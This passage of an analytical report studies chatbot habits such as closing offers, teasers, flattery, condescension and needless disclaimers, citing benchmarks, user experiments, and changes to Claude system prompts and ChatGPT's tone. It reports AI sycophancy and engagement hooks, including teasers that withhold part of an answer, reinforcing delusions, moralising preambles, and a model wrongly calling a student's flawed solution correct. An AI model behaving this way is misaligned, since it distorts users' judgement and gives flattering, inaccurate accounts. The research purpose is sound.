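That means about 435 of 1,000 answers contain an offer. The detector flags 420 answers, 392 correctly and 28 wrongly. The correction is small because the 28 false alarms offset most of the 43 missed offers.

The error can also be large. Suppose the phrase list behind the 4.31% figure wrongly flagged 1% of answers without an offer. If it caught nine offers in ten, the true rate would be 3.7%. If it caught only one in ten, the true rate would be 37%. Tannenbaum didn't report how often the list was wrong, so the published figure is consistent with both. When a habit is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If the list wrongly flagged 5% of answers without an offer, it would produce a figure above 4.31% even if the model never made an offer.

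The same correction applies to the misplacement rate, using only the answers that didn't call for an offer. If a detector had flagged offers in 300 of Model A's 500 completed answers, the corrected rate would be (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about 65%. The rate for answers that left something open would fall from 24% to about 22%. These figures assume that the detector is equally accurate in both groups, which the analyst should check. The analyst should also check for answers sorted into the wrong group, since these errors usually make the two rates look more alike than they are.

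To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to code a random sample that includes answers the detector didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. The sample also has to contain enough real offers to estimate sensitivity precisely. If it has 50 and the detector catches 45, the estimated sensitivity is 0.90, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.97. For the detector that flags 42% of answers, that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 51%.

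### What existing tests measure

Several published tests have categories whose names resemble users' complaints but which often measure something else. The user retention category in *DarkBench* tests whether the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, using prompts from people who are looking for a friend. In one, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and writes, "i could really use a friend right now". The category doesn't cover closing offers, so a chatbot could end every answer with an irrelevant offer and still get a perfect score. The sycophancy category tests whether the chatbot will bend the truth to support conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth, so it barely covers praise.

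Kran and colleagues found user retention in 77% of answers from 14 models and sycophancy in 13%. They wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so neither figure is an estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use. The newest models they tested are from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a chatbot encourages delusional thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting and easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each (The Decoder, *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*). GPT‑5 then grades every reply, scoring each instance of praise, pushback and other behaviours from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong).

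Kirgis and colleagues reused 14 of these scenarios with human graders and found that ChatGPT running GPT‑5 averaged 0.78 points of sycophancy per turn, compared with 1.66 for GPT‑4o. They describe the lower figure as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. But the points combine frequency and strength, so a developer would still need to know whether 0.78 reflects mild praise in most replies or strong praise in about a quarter of them.

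The simulated user also affects the result. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. Kimi K2 is also instructed "Do not end the conversation at any point", so its replies can't show whether an offer would keep a real person talking. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues collected, the simulated user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently while still chatting with ChatGPT.

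The best-known datasets on condescension contain human writing rather than chatbot answers. TalkDown (2019), by Zijian Wang and Christopher Potts, contains Reddit comments that someone called condescending in a reply, so it uses next-turn evidence. Wang and Potts found that software recognised condescension better when it was also given the surrounding discussion. *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), by Carla Pérez-Almendros and colleagues, contains passages from news stories about groups such as refugees and homeless people. Much of the condescension in these passages is well meant, like a chatbot's unasked reassurance. Both datasets can help in writing a coding scheme, but a detector trained on them may not recognise "you're not broken" as condescending in an answer about dating. Anyone using such a detector would need to test its accuracy on chatbot answers before relying on its counts.

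The most current scores come from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, who tested 26 models, including four released in September 2026. They wrote a code of conduct for chatbots and checked nine of its rules. One forbids unsolicited praise. Another forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for, such as a cliffhanger. The test uses 322 real opening messages from WildChat and 647 that models rewrote from real ones. These are the rates at which the September models broke the rules:

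| Model | Real messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.9% | 30.8% |

The rates cover all nine rules together, including some about pretending to be human. On flattery alone, the 26 models broke the rule in 54% of checks on average. Huang and colleagues searched millions of conversations for messages that had led ChatGPT to break a rule, and they checked a rule on a given message only if an earlier model had broken it there. Because the test uses messages on which models are likely to go wrong, it is good for comparing models, but the 54% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots flatter users.

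The failure rate also depends on whether you count checks or messages. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of checks but broke at least one rule on 32.2% of messages, because each message has about three checks. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and found that judges from OpenAI and Google ranked the models almost identically. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though all three judges could still be too strict or too lenient.

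EUDAIMONIA gives no credit for appropriate kindness, so a cold model could score well. This could happen with Grok, because its previous version, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic model that Pulipaka and colleagues tested but also the worst at acknowledging what users had shared. None of these tests separates occasions that call for an offer, a compliment or a caveat from occasions that don't, so none can measure how often these habits are misplaced. A developer who wants that rate has to collect and code the occasions themselves.

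### Long conversations and changing products

A test of single answers can misrank models for longer conversations. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. Other models' ranks changed less. Grok 4.7 and GPT‑6 Astra remained first and second, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks.

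Averages over a whole conversation can hide differences in timing. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 in ChatGPT, the two models referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often. But GPT‑4o did so mostly in the first few turns and less often after that, while GPT‑5 did so more as the user's condition worsened. An early referral may be automatic, while a later one may be a response to what the user has said, so the coding scheme records position in the conversation.

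Kirgis and colleagues also ran the same conversations through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, which most researchers use because it allows automatic testing. GPT‑4o's total for harmful behaviours was 12.70 points per turn through the API but 7.40 in ChatGPT. GPT‑5 showed a small difference in the other direction (1.95 through the API and 2.26 in ChatGPT), which could easily be due to chance with 14 conversations in each condition. OpenAI had described the API versions as matching those in ChatGPT. API results therefore can't be assumed to hold for the product until someone has compared the two.

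Results can also go out of date without announcement. In August 2025, the API version of GPT‑5 scored about ten times as many points for harmful behaviours as for protective ones, such as pushing back. By early October, the proportions had reversed under the same model name and with the same scenarios. Anyone publishing a rate should give the date and exact version tested, and keep the answers so that others can recode them.

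Replaying old conversations is one way to get realistic long ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, graded its reply, then returned to the original conversation for the next test. This keeps the real user's words, although the user was responding to a different chatbot and can't react to the new reply. GPT‑5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the earlier messages.

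Their results also reveal a trap for anyone testing a correction. GPT‑4o had produced most of the original conversations, but when Moore and colleagues ran GPT‑4o on them again, it behaved much better than it had the first time. They had expected this, because they had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so some of the worst ones won't recur. (Differences in system prompts, memory or model version may also have contributed.)

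The same thing would happen to a developer who collected 100 complaints about teasers and replayed those conversations on a corrected model. The new answers would contain fewer teasers even if the correction had done nothing. The developer should also replay the conversations on the old model, and count as improvement only the difference in the number of teasers between the two sets of new answers.

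## Testing whether users feel manipulated or talked down to

Counting how often a chatbot does something doesn't show how much it bothers users. Suppose coders find that a model praises 30% of the questions that don't call for praise, and that 3% of its answers deny a fault the user never mentioned, as in "you're not broken." Most users may skim past the praise, while a single denial may put someone off confiding in the chatbot again.

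Research on sycophancy has mostly counted how often it occurs. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and identifies five methods, including asking the model "Are you sure?" and having a second model grade the answers. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Only one used human raters, and they judged the model's overall performance.

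Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who haven't measured perception use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias". This is good advice for claims about how an answer comes across. But flattery can work best on people who don't notice it, so you can't tell from a perception test whether an answer is sycophantic without also comparing the answer with the facts.

### What complaints, insults and clicks can show

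A complaint shows how one person understood a chatbot's offer, praise or hedge, often in useful detail. The August 2025 petition *Remove Follow-Up Questions from ChatGPT* calls follow-up questions the most infuriating way ChatGPT tries to manipulate people. One of its two examples is an offer to cover alternatives to the Turing test, such as the Lovelace Test. The petition's writer says the questions may not seem annoying at first but become more infuriating with every repetition. The writer also tried to turn them off and reports that the setting seemed to work only in temporary chats.

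Both examples state exactly what the user would get, so neither is a teaser. The petition therefore suggests that repetition, or a switch that doesn't work, can make even a plain offer feel manipulative. It can't show what share of users feel this way. It appears to have collected one signature, and even a petition with many signatures doesn't count the people who like the offers.

Anger is easier to count. In November 2026, news outlets reported a study by the company Searchable of messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over a year. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) gives the number of messages as eight million. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports Searchable's findings that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

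Most of the anger in these figures followed chatbots' mistakes rather than their manners. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a lecture or a refusal on safety grounds. Lecturing is close to condescension, but the 8% figure combines it with refusals, and neither category covers praise, reassurance or offers.

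The message just before an insult is not always its cause. A user who swears at a wrong answer may already have been irritated by six earlier compliments. Other users who feel talked down to may reply politely or leave, and a search for swear words will miss them.

The chatbots resolved the problem in 24% of cases where the user insulted them and 35% of cases where the user didn't, according to 葉. People are more likely to swear when a problem is hard to fix, which could explain the gap even if the insults made no difference. The gap therefore doesn't prove NEWStalk 870's conclusion that politeness gets results.

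Users who swear at a chatbot can also be fairly happy with it. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* covers a survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots, yet 75% were satisfied with their most recent interaction.

Companies also have two other kinds of evidence, thumbs ratings and clicks, which mainly record how someone felt in the moment. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh. One answer says to stand it in a glass of water and keep it out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves. Another leaves out the fridge warning, then says that one common storage mistake ruins basil overnight and asks if the user wants to know what it is. If half of the users say yes, the teaser has a 50% acceptance rate, while the complete answer has none, even though all its readers learned about the fridge without a second message.

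Thumbs ratings apply to a whole answer, so a thumbs-up for good advice also counts in favor of the compliment before it. To measure the effect of a compliment or an offer on its own, researchers have to vary it and keep the rest of the answer the same.

### Experiments on flattering advice

The most thorough experiments so far concern advice about personal conflicts, where chatbots often side with the user. In one example from the research, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT‑4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

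In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. Reddit users had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT‑4o had taken the writer's side. Some participants read a reply that supported the writer, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users.

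One of these experiments also varied the tone, so that half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. The other varied the supposed source by telling some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out the 881 who had no memory of a conflict very similar to one of four examples. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the chatbot's instructions. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

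The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the flattering version. The scales run from 1 to 7, except for moral trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

| | Reddit dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Reddit dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
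| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattering replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to make amends, and they didn't seem to recognise it as flattery. They rated the flattering version higher on moral trust, which includes whether the adviser is truthful and genuine, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Where the researchers measured perceived objectivity, the flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A company that only asked users whether the chatbot was sincere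 would have concluded that the flattering version was better.

Participants trusted the replies less and rated them lower when they believed an AI had written them, but this belief did not detectably reduce how much the replies influenced their view of the dispute.

The case that the flattery did harm is stronger for the Reddit disputes than for the live chats. Reddit users had judged the writers to be at fault, so the writers probably owed an apology. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong might still have faced a chatbot instructed to condemn them, and being less willing to apologise would not have harmed that person.

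The high ratings are also hard to interpret because the experiments compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may have liked being flattered, disliked being condemned, or both.

The results are only indirect evidence for a developer deciding whether to remove "great question". The two versions gave opposite verdicts, so comparing them can't show what a compliment does when the advice after it stays the same. The comparison of tones is more relevant. Making a reply sound like a friend had no detectable effect on how people judged the dispute, which suggests that the verdict influenced them rather than the warmth. But the researchers didn't ask whether either tone felt condescending.

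### An experiment on follow-up questions

A chatbot's questions can annoy or please people, depending on what they want from it. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment in which 24 people, mostly students, put questions from Reddit to two GPT‑4 chatbots. One chatbot answered immediately, while the other first asked three, five or seven questions of its own.

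When the topic suited discussion, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, satisfaction averaged 3.64 out of 5 with an immediate answer and 4.33 after seven questions. Asking three or five questions did not improve satisfaction. When the topic was simple, such as where to watch a particular series, people were slightly more satisfied with the immediate answer (4.36) than after seven questions (4.17). One participant said that "time matters" and that they would prefer the direct chatbot if in a rush.

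The rating of 4.33 comes from only 12 conversations, and the researchers made several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The chatbot also asked its questions before answering, to improve the answer, whereas a closing offer comes after the answer. The experiment is more useful as a guide to method. Outside raters who read the conversations found little difference in quality between the short and long ones, so people who only read a conversation may be poor substitutes for those who had it.

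### Designing a perception test

A good test gives people answers that are the same except for one move. For the question about basil, the plain answer could be "Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water. Keep it out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves." The other versions would each change one thing:

| Version | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral addition | Adds "Basil belongs to the mint family." |
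| Praise | Opens with "Great question!" |
| Unasked reassurance | Opens with "You're not a careless cook." |
| Defensive disclaimer | Adds "I'm not a horticulturist, so please check with one." |
| Plain offer | Ends with "If you want, I can suggest a pesto recipe." |
| Omission | Leaves out the sentence about the fridge |
| Teaser | Leaves out the same sentence and ends with "One common mistake ruins basil overnight. Want to know what it is?" |

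The neutral addition shows whether people just dislike longer answers. A teaser both leaves out a fact and hints at it, so the omission is needed to separate the two effects. Comparing the omission with the plain answer shows the effect of the missing fact, and comparing the teaser with the omission shows the effect of the hint.

Few participants will care about basil, so they should bring their own questions, as they brought their own conflicts to the live chats. Software can then add the offer, praise or hedge being tested to the model's answer or remove it, while a person checks a sample to confirm that nothing else changed. The software should never remove a caveat that the user needs. Each participant should get the same version for several conversations, because some of these moves may become annoying only when they are repeated.

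After a conversation, the researchers should begin with an open question, such as "Is there anything you would change about these answers?" Asking at once whether the chatbot was condescending would put the idea into people's heads. Participants can then say how far they agree with statements like these:

- **Respect:** "The chatbot treated me as someone who can handle a straight answer."
- **Sincerity:** "What the chatbot said about me was based on something I had written."
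- **Pressure:** "I felt that I ought to reply even though I had what I needed."

The statement about sincerity doesn't use the word because people disagree about whether a machine can be sincere. Some statements should also be worded negatively, since some people agree with whatever they read. The researchers should separately check what people gained, for instance by asking where they would now keep the basil, because someone may love the teaser and still put the basil in the fridge.

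A follow-up a week later would show whether people's opinions last. Participants could rate the chatbot again, report what they did with its advice, and compare the version they used with the plain one. People who enjoyed a teaser may think less of it when they see that it held back only one short sentence. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, and this comparison would test that idea.

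The number of participants depends on how small a difference matters. If δ is the smallest difference in average rating worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary, the number of people needed for each version is about

*n* = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each version needs about 393 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 points at the usual 5% significance level. All eight versions together need over 3,100 people. By the same calculation, the roughly 400 people who saw each tone in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues were enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the experiment could have missed a smaller effect of tone.

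To find out whether praise affects two equally sized groups differently, again by 0.3 points, the test needs four times as many people, or about 1,570 for each version. The researchers should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance. If they try every combination of age, country and task, some differences will look significant by chance.

The comparisons are still worth making because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. If praise raises the respect rating by 0.3 points for 70% of users and lowers it by 0.7 points for the other 30%, the average effect is zero. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that praise was harmless, even though it made 30% of users feel less respected.

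Such disagreements may arise between people who use chatbots for different purposes, since someone who wants company may welcome a remark that irritates someone looking up a drug dose. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web, only 10% of respondents used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, so researchers would have to recruit these users deliberately to get enough of them. They should also recruit people with little formal education and non-native speakers, because an older Claude model talked down to these groups more than to other users.

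Each language needs its own tests, since all three experiments on flattery were in English with people in the United States. A literal translation of "great question" may sound warmer or stiffer than the original, and in languages such as French and German the chatbot has to choose between a formal and an informal "you". Native speakers should write the moves for each language and check that the rating statements mean the same thing. Speakers of different languages may also use a seven-point scale differently, so researchers should compare how much a move changes the ratings in each language rather than the ratings themselves.

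### When "manipulative" is accurate

People can feel manipulated when they haven't been, and can be manipulated without feeling it. The petition's writer felt manipulated by offers that hid nothing. Many participants in the flattery experiments praised the objectivity of a model that was bound to express approval of them. Whether "manipulated" is accurate depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

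One view is that manipulation requires intent. Batzner and colleagues trace the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage, and note that this meaning assumes a person with motives. By this standard, a teaser is manipulative if somebody at the company wrote or kept an instruction in order to exploit users' curiosity, but not if they wanted more specific suggestions and got teasers by accident. A compliment isn't manipulative either if it comes from example answers whose writers were being polite.

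The strength of this view is that nobody is condemned for an accident. But an outsider would need the company's instructions, its internal messages or the trial results its managers saw to apply it. Two users could receive the same teaser and lose the same information, yet only one would count as manipulated, because of a company document that neither will read. Many people also use "manipulate" more loosely. The petition's writer, for example, thinks ChatGPT manipulates users "unintentionally". Intent can also develop later, since a company that keeps a teaser after learning how it works can no longer call its effect an accident.

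On another view, an influence is manipulative if it gets around the person's judgement, whether or not anyone intended it to. A practical test is whether it would still work on someone who fully understood it. An offer to check a rental contract for unusual fees passes, because knowing what is on offer helps the user decide. The basil teaser fails, because a user who knows that the missing information is one sentence about the fridge has nothing left to accept, and may well ask why it wasn't in the answer.

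The user with the basil asked for an answer, unlike readers of detective novels, who have chosen suspense. This is a reply to critics who might say that detective novels and film trailers also hold things back.

A compliment is harder to condemn on this view. If users ignore "great question", it hasn't influenced them, so it can't have bypassed their judgement. It would be manipulative if it made them trust a weak answer more, which the matched answers could test. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that approval can change people's minds, but the approving replies also gave reasons, which is normally a fair way to persuade someone. Those reasons were one-sided, though, as the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Like the teaser, they left out something the user needed to judge well.

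A third account is based on the developer's incentives. Some orchids resemble female wasps, and males that try to mate with them spread the pollen. No orchid planned this, but the resemblance persists because it benefits the orchid and not the wasp. A chatbot's habit could persist in the same way if training or product trials favour whatever keeps people using it. By this standard, a teaser is manipulative if the company keeps it because it increases use, regardless of whether users gain anything, and so is a compliment that persists because it attracts thumbs-up ratings.

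This account can explain how manipulation might arise without a manipulator, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb a habit that encourages engagement. But companies also profit when customers return because a product is good, which isn't manipulation. The incentive matters only if the habit would have disappeared if the company had measured how much users benefited instead of how much they used the product. An incentive also doesn't prove that a company acted on it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT‑4o update and changed the teasers of March 2026, even though both may have increased use. The experiments also didn't measure whether people used the flattering model again, only whether they expected to.

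For someone who has transcripts and test results but no access to a company's files, the most workable standard for manipulation is whether a message interferes with the user's judgement. A teaser that holds back part of what the user asked for is manipulative by that standard, even if nobody intended it to be. "Great question" is usually just flattery, but flattery becomes manipulative when it replaces a reason, as when a chatbot tells a user that someone with such good taste deserves the paid plan.

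## Changing a habit and checking that it is gone

A developer who knows that a habit is misplaced and that users mind it still has to choose how to change it. The six main remedies differ in how many people they reach, how much money and effort they take, and how they tend to fail.

| Remedy | Whom it reaches | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own instruction or setting | One user | Almost nothing | People who don't notice the habit never change the setting |
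| System prompt | Everyone who uses that model in the company's app | Low | The habit remains in the model and returns wherever the prompt is absent |
| Written behaviour standard | Users of every model the company trains or tests against it | Moderate | It has no effect until training puts it into practice, and its examples may contradict its rules |
| Edited example answers | Every user of the retrained model | High | The model also learns whatever else the new examples have in common |
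| Rebalanced preference data | Every user of the retrained model | High | The answers carry over habits of the models that wrote them |
| Changed reward | Every user of the retrained model | High | The model switches to a version of the move that the reward misses |

Settings work best for matters of taste, such as praise, which some users enjoy and others want to turn off. OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and in January 2026 Anthropic added a passage to one of Claude's system prompts so that Claude could point users to its style settings. But a setting doesn't help users who haven't noticed that a chatbot flatters them or withholds information. A single control for warmth is also crude, because a user who turns it down to get rid of "great question" may lose condolences too.

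Retraining the model changes its behavior for everybody, including people who use it through the API. To reduce closing offers, a developer could delete them from example answers that complete the request and keep them in answers that leave something open. Deleting them all would teach the model never to offer anything. In new preference data, the two answers in each pair should differ only in the offer, and the answer without it should be marked as better only when the offer isn't useful.

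Preference data can change a model so much that a developer could easily overshoot and produce one that rejects corrections from users who are right. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels in their preference data, the trained model almost never gave in to objections. Edited examples can also have side effects. In the Oxford experiment, warmer example answers made five models less accurate.

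### Claude's system prompts since 2025

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can follow how it handled a habit from one model to the next. (The prompts are in English, though some of the pages that carry them have titles in other languages.)

The first Claude 4 system prompts, from May 2025, ended with a rule against flattery, which barred Claude from starting an answer by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or anything else positive. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did something stupid, and linked this rule to ChatGPT's flattery a few weeks earlier.

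The rule was still in force in August, according to Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025). It covered only the start of an answer, so Claude could obey it and still praise the user in the second sentence. Other instructions in the same prompt told Claude to point out flaws in weak theories and give honest feedback.

By February 2026 the ban on opening praise had disappeared from the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appears in Anthropic's *System Prompts*. Anthropic gave no reason. Training may have made the rule unnecessary, or the company may have found it too blunt. The table follows it and three other rules through later prompts:

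| Prompt | Bans opening praise | Discourages more than one question per answer | Bans "genuinely" | Rule about prolonging the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Never encourage the user to keep talking |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | No | Yes | No | Don't seek another turn once the user is ready to stop |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | Both of these |
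| Opus 5, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't seek another turn once the user is ready to stop |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Don't seek another turn once the user is ready to stop |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't seek another turn once the user is ready to stop |

A rule's absence from a system prompt is hard to interpret, as Anthropic's ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" shows. Anthropic dropped the ban for Opus 4.7 in April, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) doesn't contain the ban either. Anthropic restored it for Opus 5 in July (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and then for Fable 5.1.

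Opus 4.7 still had no such ban on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), so the rules within the same app depended on which model a person used. This fits Willison's view that Anthropic writes such rules to address the faults of a particular model. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, says that the models and products people write prompts for keep changing.

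When Anthropic restored the ban in July, it explained that Claude is honest by default and that words meant to convince people of this "come off as disingenuous". By 30 October, Anthropic had also told Opus 5 to avoid stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". Perhaps the model had replaced "honestly" with "honest caveat", which has much the same effect. The reason given in July already covers both, so a model that applied it wouldn't need the longer list.

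A rule can also describe the behavior to avoid instead of banning specific phrases. For Fable 5, Anthropic told Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state or motivation, including the user's. A model that followed this instruction would not tell a stranger "you're not broken", however it was phrased.

Willison took the limit on questions as a hint that Claude had been a little too pushy. The limit doesn't cover offers that begin "If you want, I can", which aren't questions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed the limit along with the rule against encouraging people to keep talking. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instead allows answers to extend over several turns and says Claude "can let the person know that it has more to add if needed".

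The new line serves Anthropic's sensible aim of short answers that people can scan quickly. But a chatbot that cuts its answer short and mentions that it has more to add is close to writing a teaser. It has written one if the missing part belonged in the answer.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tested an example from the Fable 5.1 prompt in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model copied Anthropic's sample answer almost word for word, including the suggestion to use a skateboarding axolotl instead. It then offered to add the boy's name or age or to match the colours to the party, which the sample answer does not do.

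The offer was reasonable, since a parent may well want the name on the banner. But it shows that a model can follow a sample answer closely and still add its own closing offer. The offer may also have come from instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison found that the public version of the prompt is missing some parts, such as the rules for particular features.

Some prompts require wording that users complain about. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to treat users as capable adults and keep caveats brief, but also to note in legal and financial answers that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. Under the deletion test, this note usually counts as a defensive disclaimer. Anthropic may want it for legal reasons, so a tester needs to know which disclaimers are intentional before counting them as faults.

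Anthropic has also changed its instructions about preambles. In August 2025, it told Claude to begin by saying which parts of a request it wouldn't do, but not why, because the reasons come across as "preachy and annoying". In November 2026, it told Opus 5 not to open this way, but only when people want help deciding how to vote.

All these rules apply in Claude's apps, not in the API. They can also become less effective as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic can attach a reminder to a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations.

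### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to flatter users, not to preach when refusing a request, to answer simple questions plainly, and to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. The Spec affects ChatGPT only through the training and testing that OpenAI bases on it.

OpenAI has revised the document several times. In September 2025, it expanded the principles and examples for the assistant's default personality in the section "Use appropriate style". In October, it added examples of acknowledging a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs, and discouraged language that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. On 18 August 2026, it clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's summary of that revision mentions no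 change to the rule against flattery.

The guidance on premises addresses one of the most common faults reported in ELEPHANT, accepting a premise that may be flawed. For example, someone who asks why cold water boils faster than hot needs to hear that it doesn't. The section on limits could help or harm, depending on how OpenAI trains for it. A user benefits from learning that the chatbot can't open a link, but a model could learn to begin with a list of things it can't do, as GPT‑5.2 Instant did when the user asked about archery. To prevent this, the training examples should include many requests where the right answer doesn't mention limits.

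### ChatGPT's tone after GPT‑5

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update that flattered users. When GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o that August, many users complained that the new model was cold. About a week later, OpenAI announced on X that it had made GPT‑5 warmer in response, adding mild praise such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

The main changes to ChatGPT's manner in 2026 came in quick succession:

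| Date | What OpenAI changed | Its stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | System prompt for GPT‑5.2 Instant | A more conversational personality that adapts its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT‑5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant replaced it | Fewer caveats and moralising preambles, and less of "Stop. Take a breath." |
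| 16 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant | A better follow-up tone and less teaser-style phrasing |
| 5 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant replaced it | Shorter answers and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, with the warmth kept |
| 28 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant | More natural conversation, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

The order of events suggests that some corrections caused new complaints. OpenAI added warmth after GPT‑5, and in October it trained the model to respond to distress. By March it acknowledged that GPT‑5.2 Instant could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. But each release changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the dates alone which change had which effect. The teasers are a separate case because they probably came from the system prompt.

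OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT‑5.3 Instant on questions about subjects such as medicine and law. It gives no figures for tone, including how often the model asks follow-up questions. The page prints two answers from each model, but none of the four ends with an offer, so they can't show a drop in offers.

One pair of answers shows a different fault. A student has tried to solve √(*x* + 7) = *x* − 1 and asks "look okay?" Squaring both sides gives *x*² − 3*x* − 6 = 0, but the student has written *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0. GPT‑5.5 Instant begins "Yes - this is correct" and lists the steps that the student supposedly got right. It finds the mistake only after testing the student's solution, *x* = 3, and then reaches the right solution, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

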